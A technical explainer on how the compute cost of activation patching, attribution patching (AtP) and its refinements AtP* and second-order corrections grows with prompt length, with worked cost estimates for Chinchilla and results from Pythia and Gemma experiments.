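# How the cost of causal interventions and attribution graphs grows with prompt length

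## Activation patching and the cost of testing every component at every position

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Much of the work on language models is localisation, which means finding the internal parts that cause a given behaviour, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The standard causal test is activation patching, in which a researcher replaces one internal value with its value on a different prompt, reruns the rest of the model, and measures how much the output changes. Attribution graphs, a newer approach, show how internal features influence each other and the output on a single prompt.

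Activation patching takes more compute on long prompts because there are more positions to test and each run of the model takes more compute. These increases multiply, so testing every component at every position takes at least four times as much compute when the prompt is twice as long. The total hardly matters for a prompt of a few words, but with two pages of text and a large model, it approaches the compute used to train the model.

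### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token's place in the prompt is a position, so a prompt of T tokens has T positions. At each position the model holds a list of d numbers, called the residual stream, where d is the model's width. Each of the model's L layers adds its results to the residual stream without erasing what was there. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) therefore writes the final state as the initial token embedding plus the sum of all the layers' contributions. Because of this additive structure, it makes sense to talk about the contribution of one part.

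Each layer has two stages. The first, attention, moves information between positions using several attention heads that run in parallel. At every position, each head computes a vector called a query, compares it with vectors called keys from that position and all earlier ones, and uses the results as weights to average a third set of vectors, called values. This restriction to the current and earlier positions is called causal attention, and it means that a change at one position can affect later positions but not earlier ones. The second stage, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. It is made up of neurons, each of which computes a single number from the residual stream and adds back a fixed vector scaled by that number.

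A forward pass runs the model once over a prompt and produces a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. A backward pass starts from a number computed from those logits and works back through the layers to find the gradient, the rate at which that number would change with each internal value. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass.

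A site is a component of the model, such as one head's output or one neuron, counted once whatever the prompt. A node is a site at one particular position. Patching tests nodes, and S sites and T positions make S × T of them. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) also identify nodes as pairs of a token position and a site in *AtP*, a Google DeepMind study of substitutes for patching that need less compute. Researchers can choose what to treat as a site. Neel Nanda's post *Attribution Patching* describes a range from the entire residual stream at one position to a specific neuron at a specific layer and position.

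### Replacing one activation

Activation patching requires a clean prompt, which shows the behaviour being studied, and a corrupted prompt, which is very similar but has a different answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) pairs "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations (the model's internal values) from one of them. The researcher then runs the model on the other prompt again, replacing a single activation with the stored one.

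Kramár and colleagues define the effect of a node n on one pair of prompts as a difference between two values of a metric m, a number computed from the model's output:

I(n) = m(clean prompt, with n set to its value on the corrupted prompt) − m(clean prompt)

Suppose the metric is the probability of "Paris", which is 0.9 on the clean prompt and falls to 0.3 when one head's output at the last position is replaced with its output from the Colosseum prompt. That node's effect is −0.6. Patching most neurons would barely change the probability. Because the overwritten activation feeds into everything downstream, the measured effect includes every indirect route by which the node influences the answer, and each node needs its own forward pass.

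Zhang and Nanda patch in the opposite direction, putting a clean activation into the corrupted run and measuring how much of the right answer returns. Both directions are common and take the same amount of compute. Both also need the two prompts to line up, because the replacement for a node at position 12 comes from position 12 in the other prompt. The documentation for *transformer_lens.patching*, the TransformerLens module for such experiments, therefore recommends using prompts with the same number of tokens.

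Even an exactly computed patching effect depends on the chosen corrupted prompt and metric. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting factual prompts like the Eiffel Tower one in GPT-2 XL, swapping the subject for a similar one and adding random noise to the subject's embedding. Noise produced a peak in the MLP effects two to five times higher than swapping did, and the peak that earlier researchers had reported around layer 16 did not stand out at all under swapping. They recommend swapping, because it keeps the model on familiar kinds of input, and using the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers as the metric. A researcher can calculate several metrics from the same stored logits with almost no extra computation, but a new corrupted prompt requires patching everything again.

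### Two meanings of "faithful"

Researchers in this field call a result faithful in two senses, and a method can succeed in one while failing in the other.

When exact patching takes too much compute, researchers estimate its results, usually from a gradient. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) define the estimation error as the true effect minus the estimated one. They treat the exact patching result as the true effect, so exact patching has no estimation error by definition.

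The other sense concerns circuits. A circuit is a subset of nodes and edges (direct connections between nodes) that a researcher claims is responsible for a behaviour. Circuit faithfulness is the extent to which the behaviour survives when the researcher removes or corrupts everything outside the circuit. Jantsch and colleagues run a test of this type on heads and neurons. They rank all the heads and neurons by an attribution score, restore the top-ranked ones step by step, and track the model's confidence in the right token. They call the resulting score recovery. In a companion test, they remove the top-ranked components and check whether that confidence collapses.

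Their results show that the two senses can differ widely. In one task, indirect object identification (IOI), the model must finish a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a gradient estimate of patching effects reached a recovery score of 84.39, and their own method reached 86.87. Ranking attention heads by the size of their activations, which does not estimate causal effects, reached 93.07. The test sets removed components to zero instead of using values from a matched prompt, which may favour some rankings over others, but the order still suggests that a recovery score is not a reliable measure of how accurately a method estimates causal effects.

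Patching can also miss parts of a circuit when the effect of each component is measured exactly, as it was when Zhang and Nanda patched each attention head of GPT-2 small on IOI, where earlier work had established a circuit by hand. They swapped names in the prompts, used the logit difference as the metric, and counted a head as detected when its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. They found one of the three heads that copy the right name to the output and neither of the two that detect the repeated name. They concluded that recovering the whole circuit required both manual inspection and a finer method that patches along chosen paths.

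### Operations in one pass and in a sweep

A sweep patches every node, one at a time. The compute it requires is the number of nodes multiplied by the compute for one forward pass, and both factors grow with prompt length.

Most of a forward pass consists of multiplying by the model's parameters. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition at every position, so P parameters and T positions cost 2PT operations. Attention adds the work of comparing positions with one another. In each layer the heads together match T queries against T keys, for 2dT² operations, and then combine T values at each of T positions, for another 2dT². Over L layers the total is

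C(T) ≈ 2PT + 4LdT²

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, itemise the same products, together with smaller terms that the formula drops. A sweep needs S × T such passes, which gives

S × T × C(T) ≈ 2SPT² + 4SLdT³

Doubling a short prompt quadruples the cost because the T² term dominates, while at extremely long lengths the T³ term dominates and doubling multiplies the cost by eight. The two terms are equal when 2P = 4LdT. In a standard transformer, each layer has about 4d² parameters in its attention matrices and 8d² in its MLP, so P ≈ 12Ld² and the crossover is at T = 6d. The effective exponent, 2 + T/(T + 6d), rises gradually from near 2 for short prompts to 2.5 at the crossover, and approaches 3 as prompts get longer.

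The crossover depends only on the model's width. It comes at 3,840 tokens for the smallest model in Hoffmann and colleagues' comparison of operation counts, which has 73 million parameters and a width of 640. It comes at 49,152 tokens for Chinchilla, their 70-billion-parameter model, which has a width of 8,192. Large models reach the cubic regime at longer prompts than small ones because the parameter work per token grows with the square of the width, while the attention work grows only in proportion to it. The small model's figure is rough because the rule P ≈ 12Ld² leaves out the embedding tables, which make up much of a small model. The rule counts only 49 million of the 73 million parameters, and counting them all would move the crossover to about 5,700 tokens.

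Published formulas disagree by a factor of two in the attention term. Kaplan and colleagues give 2P + 2LdT operations per token, which puts the crossover at 12d, and they treat the attention term as minor below that length. The difference comes from causal attention, where each position needs to be compared only with itself and earlier positions, so half of the T² comparisons are unnecessary. *CWM* (2025), the technical report of a code-writing model, starts from the full count and then halves it for this reason. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) notes that other researchers count twice as many attention operations as Kaplan and colleagues. Software that skips the unnecessary comparisons moves the two crossovers to 7,680 and 98,304 tokens but doesn't change the exponents.

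Jantsch and colleagues give the compute required for exact patching as O(M·S²), where M is the number of components and S is the sequence length. This expression includes only the attention part of a pass, which is the smaller part until the prompt reaches the crossover length. If M includes a separate copy of each component for every position, M also grows with S and the total is cubic.

The same authors also timed activation patching with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It took 14.88 seconds on Known 1000, a set of short factual statements, and 5,370.65 seconds on SQuAD v2.0, where each question comes with a paragraph of context. These times cover whole datasets, which differ in their number of prompts as well as in length, so the ratio of 361 does not measure scaling. Comparing patching with the authors' own method on the same data gives a better indication, since that method needs one forward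 and one backward pass per prompt. Patching took 3 times as long on the short prompts and 42 times as long on the long ones. The number of prompts cancels out of this comparison, so the increase from 3 to 42 roughly reflects the growth in separate passes per prompt, though differences in how well each program uses the hardware will also have contributed.

### Chinchilla 70B on 1,024 tokens

Chinchilla makes a convenient worked example because its dimensions and its training budget are both public. It has 80 layers, and each MLP has 32,768 neurons, four times the width. That comes to about 2.6 million neuron sites. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, or some two pages of text, there are

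80 × 32,768 × 1,024 ≈ 2.7 billion nodes

which is the count that Kramár and colleagues cite as their reason for wanting an approximation. One forward pass over such a prompt costs 2 × 70 billion × 1,024 ≈ 1.43 × 10¹⁴ operations for the parameters. Attention adds 4 × 80 × 8,192 × 1,024² ≈ 2.7 × 10¹², less than 2 per cent of the total. Multiplying 1.46 × 10¹⁴ operations by 2.7 billion passes gives about 3.9 × 10²³.

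Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher. They put that budget at 5.76 × 10²³ operations, or 6.3 × 10²³ by a fuller count. Patching every neuron once, on one pair of prompts, would therefore take about two-thirds of the computation used to train the model. The sweep's 2.7 billion passes process about 2.7 trillion tokens, nearly twice the 1.4 trillion in the training run, but each token takes a third as much computation because the sweep needs no backward pass.

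Doubling the prompt to 2,048 tokens doubles the number of nodes and slightly more than doubles the operations per pass. The total rises by a factor of 4.1, to 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The table extends the calculation to the crossover length. Its lower rows are calculated for a model of Chinchilla's shape and may include prompts longer than Chinchilla itself can handle.

| Prompt length (tokens) | Neuron nodes | Operations per pass | Operations per sweep | Sweep as a multiple of the training budget |
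|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.7 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 0.7 |
| 2,048 | 5.4 billion | 3.0 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 |
| 8,192 | 21 billion | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 49 |
| 49,152 | 129 billion | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | about 3,000 |

Sweeping a small model takes far less compute, but the compute grows with prompt length in the same way. The 73-million-parameter model has 10 layers of 2,560 neurons, which gives 26 million neuron nodes on 1,024 tokens, and a sweep takes about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Hoffmann and colleagues used 6 × 10¹⁸ as the smallest training budget in one of their experiments, so even for this small model a sweep is comparable with a modest training run.

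### Savings that leave the exponent alone

A competent researcher would not run the sweep exactly as described above, because much of each patched pass repeats work from the clean pass. Under causal attention, patching a node at position t leaves all earlier positions unchanged, so their stored keys and values can be reused and only position t and later positions need fresh computation. This reuse involves no approximation. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026), a paper on storing keys and values for ordinary text generation, explains that the entries for a prefix never depend on later tokens, so they are identical whether the model processed the prefix alone or as part of a longer text. The argument applies only to true prefixes, because the entries for a passage from the middle of a text also depend on what came before it.

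Activations in the layers below the patched one also stay the same. A typical node sits halfway along the prompt and halfway up the stack, so reusing the activations at earlier positions and in lower layers leaves about a quarter of the parameter work to redo. The fraction is somewhat higher for attention because later positions attend to more tokens. For Chinchilla on 1,024 tokens, this reduces the sweep to about 10²³ operations, though doubling the prompt length still quadruples that number.

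Caching saves far more computation when the researcher tests only the end of the prompt. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses this cache only for interventions at the final position. The software processes the prompt once, keeps the prefix, and recomputes only the suffix for each intervention. Patching all of Chinchilla's neurons at the last of 1,024 positions in this way would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly a million times fewer than the full sweep. One factor of 1,024 comes from not reprocessing the prefix, and the other comes from not testing it, which narrows the question being answered. According to the paper, the optimisation does not carry over unchanged to interventions at earlier positions.

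Nodes at positions before the first token where the two prompts differ need no test, because causal attention guarantees that their activations are identical and patching them changes nothing. In one pair that Kramár and colleagues use, the clean prompt is about which country Barcelona is in and the corrupted prompt is about which country Beijing is in, so every position before the city's name can be skipped. If two long prompts differ only near the end, few positions need testing. The saving therefore depends on where the researcher places the difference.

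Batching runs many patched copies of a prompt through the processor together, which saves time but doesn't reduce the number of operations. It works best when the copies are the same length, because they then need no padding tokens. Each copy takes up memory in proportion to its length, so fewer copies of a long prompt fit in a batch. Batching therefore saves less time on long prompts, where researchers most want the savings.

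Patching coarser sites saves more computation. Chinchilla has 64 attention heads per layer against 32,768 neurons, so a sweep over head outputs needs 512 times fewer passes. On a 1,024-token prompt, that is 5.2 million passes and about 8 × 10²⁰ operations. Splitting each head into query, key, value and output, as Kramár and colleagues do, quadruples both figures. They remark that the popular practice of patching large components on short prompts poses no performance problem and gains nothing from their approximations. Coarser patching loses resolution, however, since a layer or head with a large effect may contain thousands of numbers of which only a few matter.

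As a compromise between coarse and fine patching, a researcher can group nodes into blocks, patch each block as a unit, and then search inside the blocks with large effects. Kramár and colleagues tested both fixed blocks and blocks nested inside larger ones, and they note that larger blocks take longer to search but smaller blocks leave more of them to patch. The method also relies on a block's effect being close to the sum of its nodes' effects. If two nodes push the answer in opposite directions, their block can look unimportant even though both nodes matter. With a fixed block size, the number of blocks still grows with prompt length, and the compute needed to patch them all grows as T² or more.

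To lower the exponent, a researcher has to stop testing positions separately. In their IOI experiment, Zhang and Nanda patched each head's output at all positions at once. This makes the number of passes independent of prompt length, but the results no longer show at which positions a head's output matters.

### Averaging over prompts

Patching one pair of prompts gives evidence only about that pair. Researchers usually want to know what a component does across a class of inputs, so Kramár and colleagues define a node's contribution as the absolute value of its average effect over a distribution of prompt pairs. Each pair requires its own sweep. Their reduced version of the IOI task, built from six names, contains 120 pairs. Zhang and Nanda average their IOI results over 500 prompts.

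Patching neurons in Chinchilla at 1,024 tokens would take about 80 times the model's training compute for 120 prompt pairs, and about 340 times for 500. Averaging over pairs multiplies the total by a constant and doesn't change how it grows with T, but it easily cancels the savings from caching and a fair part of the savings from coarser sites. Even with attention heads as sites and short prompts, patching takes many passes. When Jantsch and colleagues compared their method with exact patching on IOI, they scored all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 200 samples, which is about 205,000 patched passes at one pass per head and sample.

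Only exact patching can measure the error of an approximate method, as in that comparison, which requires knowing the true effects. Kramár and colleagues say they considered only a small set of prompt distributions, many of them a single pair, because exact patching takes so much compute. The three single pairs they report on are 8 to 16 tokens long. An error rate measured at that length may not hold for a prompt of several thousand tokens, where an exhaustive check on a large model is infeasible.

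## Estimating every effect from one gradient: attribution patching and AtP*

Attribution patching (AtP) estimates the patching effect of every node from three runs of the model, however long the prompt is. Neel Nanda proposed it in *Attribution Patching* as a fast way to find candidates for exact patching, and he warned that the estimates are poor for some kinds of node. Kramár and colleagues found two reasons why AtP can make an important node look unimportant, and they fixed both in an improved version, AtP*. The fixes take extra compute, but the number of passes needed for the estimates still doesn't depend on prompt length.

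### Three runs for all the nodes

Consider a single node and treat the metric m as a function of that node's activation alone, with everything downstream recomputed. Write a for the activation on the clean prompt and a′ for its value on the corrupted prompt. Exact patching measures m(a′) − m(a). A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the function with its tangent at a, which gives

m(a′) − m(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

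where the gradient ∂m/∂a comes from the clean run. For a vector, such as a head's output, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The right-hand side is the AtP estimate. Nanda patches clean activations into the corrupted run, so he takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt instead.

Three passes through the model give every value in this formula for all nodes. A forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives every a′, and a forward pass on the clean prompt gives every a. A backward pass through the clean run gives every gradient, because it starts at the output and uses each layer's gradient to compute the one below. Each estimate then takes only a few multiplications and additions.

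If a backward pass costs twice as much as a forward pass, the total is equivalent to four forward passes:

4 × C(T) ≈ 8PT + 16LdT²

About half the compute in an ordinary backward pass goes into parameter gradients. AtP doesn't use these, so software that skips them can bring the total closer to three forward passes' worth of compute. Kramár and colleagues say that AtP runs in O(1) passes, meaning that the number of passes stays constant as the prompt grows. Each pass still takes more compute on a longer prompt. Doubling a short prompt doubles AtP's compute, and doubling an extremely long one quadruples it. The effective exponent is 1 + T/(T + 6d), exactly one less than for a sweep.

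Nanda calculates that patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, so AtP needs about 30,000 times less compute. The same calculation for all the neurons of Chinchilla on 1,024 tokens gives a factor of about 670 million (5.8 × 10¹⁴ operations instead of 3.9 × 10²³). Nanda concedes that such comparisons are somewhat unfair, since a researcher could patch each head at all positions together and split only the important ones by position. Compared with patching every component at every position, AtP's advantage grows in proportion to the prompt length T.

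AtP estimates are also additive. The estimate for an attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads, and the estimate for a head across the whole prompt is the sum of its estimates at each position. Researchers can therefore get coarse estimates from fine-grained ones with almost no extra computation, though the results are only as accurate as the linear approximation.

That approximation is more accurate for small components than for large ones. When Nanda compared AtP with exact patching on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, it did well for head outputs, queries, keys and values, but badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. He attributes the failure on the residual stream to layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each stage uses it. Replacing the entire stream is a large change relative to its size, and a tangent is accurate only for small changes. The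 edge version of AtP, covered in a later section, can also be inaccurate. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that it correlates only weakly with exact patching (R² = 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit).

### A saturated attention weight

Attention weights come from a softmax, which exponentiates each query–key score and divides by the total so that the weights sum to one. A weight very close to 0 or 1 is saturated, meaning that its gradient with respect to the scores is almost zero, even if a large change in the scores would change the weight a lot.

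Suppose a head can attend to only two positions, A and B, with scores of 8 and 0. The weight on A is e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁰) = 0.99966. Suppose also that the metric equals 4 times this weight. On the corrupted prompt, A has a different key, which would give it a score of −2.

Exact patching puts in the corrupted key and recomputes the softmax. The weight on A falls to 0.119, and the metric falls from 4.00 to 0.48, an effect of −3.52. AtP uses the slope of the softmax at the starting point instead. For a weight w that slope is w(1 − w), here 0.000335, so the estimate is

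4 × 0.000335 × (−10) ≈ −0.013

This estimate is about 260 times too small. The key would rank near the bottom of thousands of nodes, even though changing it reduces the metric almost to zero.

Kramár and colleagues found this pattern in Pythia-12B, the largest model they tested. On a prompt about Barcelona and Spain, AtP ranked many keys and queries far too low, and patching many of these changed the attention weights substantially.

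### Recomputing the softmax

Their query–key fix calculates the new attention weights exactly and applies the linear approximation only after them. In the example, the weight changes by −0.880 and the metric changes by 4 per unit of weight, so the corrected estimate is −3.52. This matches the exact effect because nothing after the softmax in the example is non-linear. A real model has many more layers, and Zhang and Wang trace most of AtP's error to downstream non-linearity, which this fix doesn't correct.

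The fix is simple for queries because a patched query changes only the attention weights of its own position. The researcher can therefore combine all the corrupted queries with the clean keys in a single attention computation, then multiply the changes in attention weight by their gradients to estimate the effect of patching each query.

Keys are harder because patching the key at position t changes one score for every query that can attend to t. Each query's weights must sum to one, so its other weights change too. Recomputing T weights for each of T queries, separately for each of T keys, takes O(T³) operations per head. Assuming one operation per weight and no saving from causal attention, this would add about 4 per cent to the computation in a forward pass of Chinchilla at 1,024 tokens, and the equivalent of 46 forward passes at 49,152 tokens.

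Kramár and colleagues avoid the cubic cost by not recomputing the other weights. For one query, let wⱼ be its clean weight on position j, and let Δₜ be the change in its score for position t when that key is patched. The new weight w′ₜ follows directly from the old one, because the change in score simply adds to the log-odds:

log(w′ₜ / (1 − w′ₜ)) = log(wₜ / (1 − wₜ)) + Δₜ

The other weights all grow or shrink by a common factor and keep their proportions to one another. A single number therefore describes the change in the whole set of weights:

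sₜ = (w′ₜ − wₜ) / (1 − wₜ)

Now let gⱼ be the gradient of the metric with respect to wⱼ, and let b be the average of these gradients, weighted by the clean attention weights. The estimated effect that the patched key has through this query is

rₜ = sₜ × (gₜ − b)

The average b is computed once per query. Each key then takes a fixed number of operations, so the work is O(T) per query and O(T²) per head. Summing rₜ over the queries gives the estimate for the key.

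In the two-position example, s is about −2,625 and g − b is about 0.00134, so their product is again −3.52. When a weight is almost 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero, which can make s this large and cause ordinary computer arithmetic to lose precision or overflow. The published algorithm therefore works with logarithms and treats the largest weight separately.

Applying the fix to all queries and keys takes less compute in total than two forward passes. This compute is O(T²) in the prompt length T and grows no faster than that of attention, so AtP scales with the same exponent as before.

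### Effects that cancel

AtP can also miss a node whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. A node affects the output directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later heads and MLPs do. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If AtP estimates the direct effect correctly but overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, at −0.99, its estimate of the total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

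The repair, which Kramár and colleagues call GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer. Each time, it sets to zero the gradient that flows through that layer's contribution to the residual stream, as if the layer's output stayed fixed at its clean value. This gives L estimates for each node, where Îₗ is the estimate with layer l dropped, and GradDrop combines their absolute values:

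score(n) = (|Î₁(n)| + … + |Î_L(n)|) / (L − 1)

The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the node's own layer removes its estimate altogether.

If the indirect effect in the example runs through a single later layer, dropping that layer gives an estimate of 1.00. In a model of 11 layers, dropping the node's own layer gives 0 and dropping each of the other nine gives 0.01, so the score is 1.09/10 = 0.109. This is close to the true total only by coincidence, since the same node would score 0.035 in a model of 41 layers. GradDrop moves such nodes up the ranking, but its scores don't accurately measure their effects.

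GradDrop needs L backward passes, but reusing intermediate results reduces this to the equivalent of (L + 1)/2. Gradients above the dropped layer stay the same, so only the part of the pass below it needs repeating. For Chinchilla's 80 layers, this is 40.5 backward passes, or about 81 forward passes if one backward pass counts as two forward passes. The number of passes depends on the model's depth, not the prompt's length. GradDrop needs far less compute than a sweep, but it can need more than checking a short list of candidates.

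The evidence that direct and indirect effects cancel comes from a few neurons. Kramár and colleagues took the largest false negatives that GradDrop corrected in Pythia-12B and divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with a nonzero direct effect. The first two fit the explanation well. The third neuron has no direct effect, so any cancellation there must be between indirect effects. The same is true of every neuron before the last position, because its MLP output reaches the final prediction only through later attention. On a long prompt, these are nearly all the neuron nodes.

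### Verification and the cost of verified recall

Kramár and colleagues intend AtP as a filter for exact patching. In a step they call verification, the researcher patches nodes one at a time, starting with those that have the highest estimated effect. Identifying and removing each false positive takes only one forward pass.

False negatives take much more computation to find. Verification finds an underrated node only if it continues down to that node's place in the ranking, and nothing in the estimates indicates that such a node exists. On Chinchilla with 1,024 tokens, exposing 1,000 false positives takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, while reaching an important node that AtP ranked one-millionth takes 1.5 × 10²⁰. Ruling out all false negatives by exact patching requires the full sweep. Kramár and colleagues also give a statistical bound on the size of any missed effect, which relies on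 random sampling and belongs with the methods for reducing the number of positions.

A node's true contribution is the absolute value of its average effect over prompt pairs. To reduce the risk of false negatives, the AtP estimate instead averages the absolute values of the estimated effects. This prevents estimation errors with opposite signs from hiding a node that matters, but it can overrate a node whose effect changes sign between prompt pairs.

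The AtP* paper compares methods by their cost of verified recall, which is the total number of forward passes needed to compute the estimates and then verify nodes in order of estimated effect until all K nodes with the largest true effects have been found. An oracle ranking would need K passes. Patching N nodes in random order takes about N × K/(K + 1) passes on average. That means patching half the nodes to find the most important one, and 91 per cent of them to find the top ten.

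### Results on Pythia and Gemma models

Kramár and colleagues used four models from Pythia, a family of open language models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ran separate tests on MLP neurons and on attention nodes (the query, key, value and output of each head). The metric was the negative log probability of the correct next token. They compared AtP with brute force and with three methods that patch many nodes together, two using blocks and one using random subsets.

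Even a very short prompt can leave about 2.9 million neuron nodes to test. Pythia-12B has 36 layers of 20,480 neurons, and the Barcelona prompt differs from its corrupted version at most four positions. Brute force would need about 1.5 million passes on average to find the most important node and 2.7 million to find the top ten. Plain AtP computes its estimates with the equivalent of four passes before verification starts.

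AtP outperformed all the alternatives, and AtP* improved on it further. The query–key fix accounted for most of the improvement on attention nodes in the Barcelona prompt, while GradDrop corrected the worst-ranked neurons. The few remaining false negatives largely dropped out of the comparison when it required finding only 90 per cent of the top nodes. On a summary score that averages the compute needed across values of K, AtP* sometimes looked worse than AtP with the query–key fix alone, because GradDrop adds passes before verification begins, even when there are no errors for it to correct.

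Kramár and colleagues also tested two sets of prompts, the 120 IOI pairs and 100 pairs in which the model had to choose between "a" and "an". AtP still performed well on both. GradDrop helped less, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt and averaging over many prompts dilutes it. They therefore recommend AtP* for a single pair. For many pairs, they recommend AtP with only the query–key fix for attention nodes and plain AtP for neurons.

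On the IOI prompts, AtP* did notably worse when the true effects came from putting clean activations into the corrupted run rather than the reverse, and the team had no satisfactory explanation. They also evaluated only rankings, so their results do not show how close the estimated effects are to the true ones.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) provides that comparison for MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 14,336 neurons per layer. The paper uses three layers and 30 groups of prompts for each of three tasks: IOI, factual completion, and subject–verb agreement. The table gives the summed absolute error as a percentage of the summed absolute effects, followed by seconds per layer. The middle columns replace the estimates for a few hundred top-ranked neurons with exact measurements.

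| Task | AtP | AtP ranking plus checks | AtP* ranking plus checks | Exact patching of every neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1.47%, 0.29 s | 1.29%, 2.61 s | 1.29%, 3.46 s | 0%, 125 s |
| Factual completion | 1.83%, 0.28 s | 1.73%, 1.29 s | 1.72%, 2.69 s | 0%, 53 s |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.40%, 0.29 s | 0.91%, 1.67 s | 0.90%, 2.62 s | 0%, 69 s |

AtP was 190 to 430 times faster than exact patching, with a total error below 2 per cent. Ranking by AtP* took about 1.3 to 2 times as long as ranking by AtP and hardly changed the error. The query–key fix does not apply to neurons, so this comparison tests only GradDrop. It is also a weak test, because GradDrop is meant to correct a few badly underestimated nodes, which have little influence on an error summed over thousands. In the main experiment, however, Zhang and colleagues found nearly all of the ten largest effects by checking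 neurons in the order given by plain AtP. GradDrop therefore seems to add little for MLP neurons on tasks like these.

These results don't settle the question for other nodes and prompts. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that Sharkey and colleagues listed the adequacy of AtP's first-order approximation as an open problem in 2025.

### Test prompts of 7 to 15 tokens

The three single prompt pairs in the Pythia experiments are very short. The counts below include the marker that opens each prompt but not the answer token, which was included in the range of 8 to 16 tokens given earlier. The last column leaves out the tokens that both prompts share at the start.

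| Prompt pair | Input tokens | Positions that can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona and Beijing | 7 | 4 |
| IOI | 15 | 5 |
| Random text | 13 | 12 |

The number of passes is constant because of how a backward pass works, so this doesn't need testing on long prompts. The experiments on short prompts show that both kinds of false negative occur in real models and that the repairs reduce them. AtP was only somewhat less effective on the random pair, which is some reassurance because the two texts have nothing in common and patching therefore disturbs far more than a single circuit.

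Attention saturation could well become more common on long prompts, making AtP fail more often. The weights for each query sum to one, so the average weight falls as the number of positions grows. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, a small weight α becomes large only once its score has changed by about log(1/α). This change is 2.7 for a head that spreads its attention evenly over 15 positions and 9.2 for one that spreads it over 10,000.

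Suppose that a head spreads its attention evenly and a patched key raises one score by 10. With 15 positions, the weight rises by 0.93 and AtP predicts 0.62, a tolerable error. With 10,000 positions, the weight rises by 0.69 and AtP predicts 0.001. Trained heads rarely spread their attention so evenly, so this only illustrates how length could make plain AtP worse. The query–key fix would calculate the new weight correctly in both cases, which makes it more valuable on long prompts if such jumps are common. They may be uncommon. *Whose Effect Is It?* found that holding the attention weights fixed preserved 0.90 of the effect of patches that replace a whole state. Patches of single keys and queries are a different case, since they can act only through the attention weights.

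Cancellation may also change with prompt length, because an early token can influence the answer through more intermediate positions. Even if the proportion of false negatives stayed the same, their number would grow with the number of nodes, and a fixed verification budget would cover a smaller share of the ranking.

Patching each whole layer at each position in Chinchilla takes 81,920 passes for a 1,024-token prompt and 3.9 million for a 49,152-token prompt, so an approximation would still save a great deal of compute. But Kramár and colleagues doubt that AtP is a good approximation for coarse nodes, such as whole layers or groups of layers, where the changes are larger and less linear. Nanda suggests holding the scaling factor in layer normalisation fixed during the backward pass. In a simplified model of that step, Kramár and colleagues found that this generally helped when the clean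 and corrupted activations pointed more than 60 degrees apart, and often hurt when they were closer. They didn't test it on a language model. For coarse nodes, they recommend exact patching where it is practical. If a long context means that would still take too many passes, they suggest patching blocks of nodes for a single prompt pair and random subsets for many pairs.

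## Correcting the gradient estimate: second-order terms and other replacements

AtP assumes that the gradient stays the same while an activation moves from its clean value to its corrupted one. Zhang and Wang add a second-order term to account for how the gradient changes along the way. On prompts of about a dozen tokens, their correction removes up to 82 per cent of AtP's error on the most important attention heads. But an accurate correction needs a separate computation for each component, which takes longer than patching that component exactly. Three other methods need less computation and use a fixed number of passes. Layer-wise Target Propagation and RelP change the rules of the backward pass, and Guided-AP learns the typical error from a small sample of exact measurements.

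### The second-order term

Write δ for the change in activation, a′ − a. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. Extending the Taylor expansion by one term gives

m(a + δ) − m(a) = δ · ∂m/∂a + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ

The first term on the right is the AtP estimate, so the other two make up its error. The remainder Φ is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change and L₃ bounds how fast the Hessian varies between a and a′. For small changes, the Hessian term therefore dominates the error.

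Software can compute this term without building the matrix H. A backward pass gives the gradient, and a second backward pass, through the dot product of that gradient with δ, gives the Hessian-vector product (HVP) Hδ. The corrected estimate is the AtP estimate plus half the dot product of Hδ with δ.

If δ is large, the remainder can be larger than the term being corrected. The multi-step version divides the path from a to a′ into K equal steps and computes a new gradient and HVP at the start of each. The bound on each step's remainder is K³ times smaller, and there are K steps, so the bound on the total error falls as 1/K².

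The steps matter for the saturated attention weight from the previous section, where the true effect was −3.52 and AtP estimated −0.013. A single HVP changes the estimate only to −0.080, because a saturated softmax has a tiny second derivative as well as a tiny slope. Five steps give −3.80, which is 8 per cent too large in magnitude. The query–key fix in AtP* is exact here and needs no steps.

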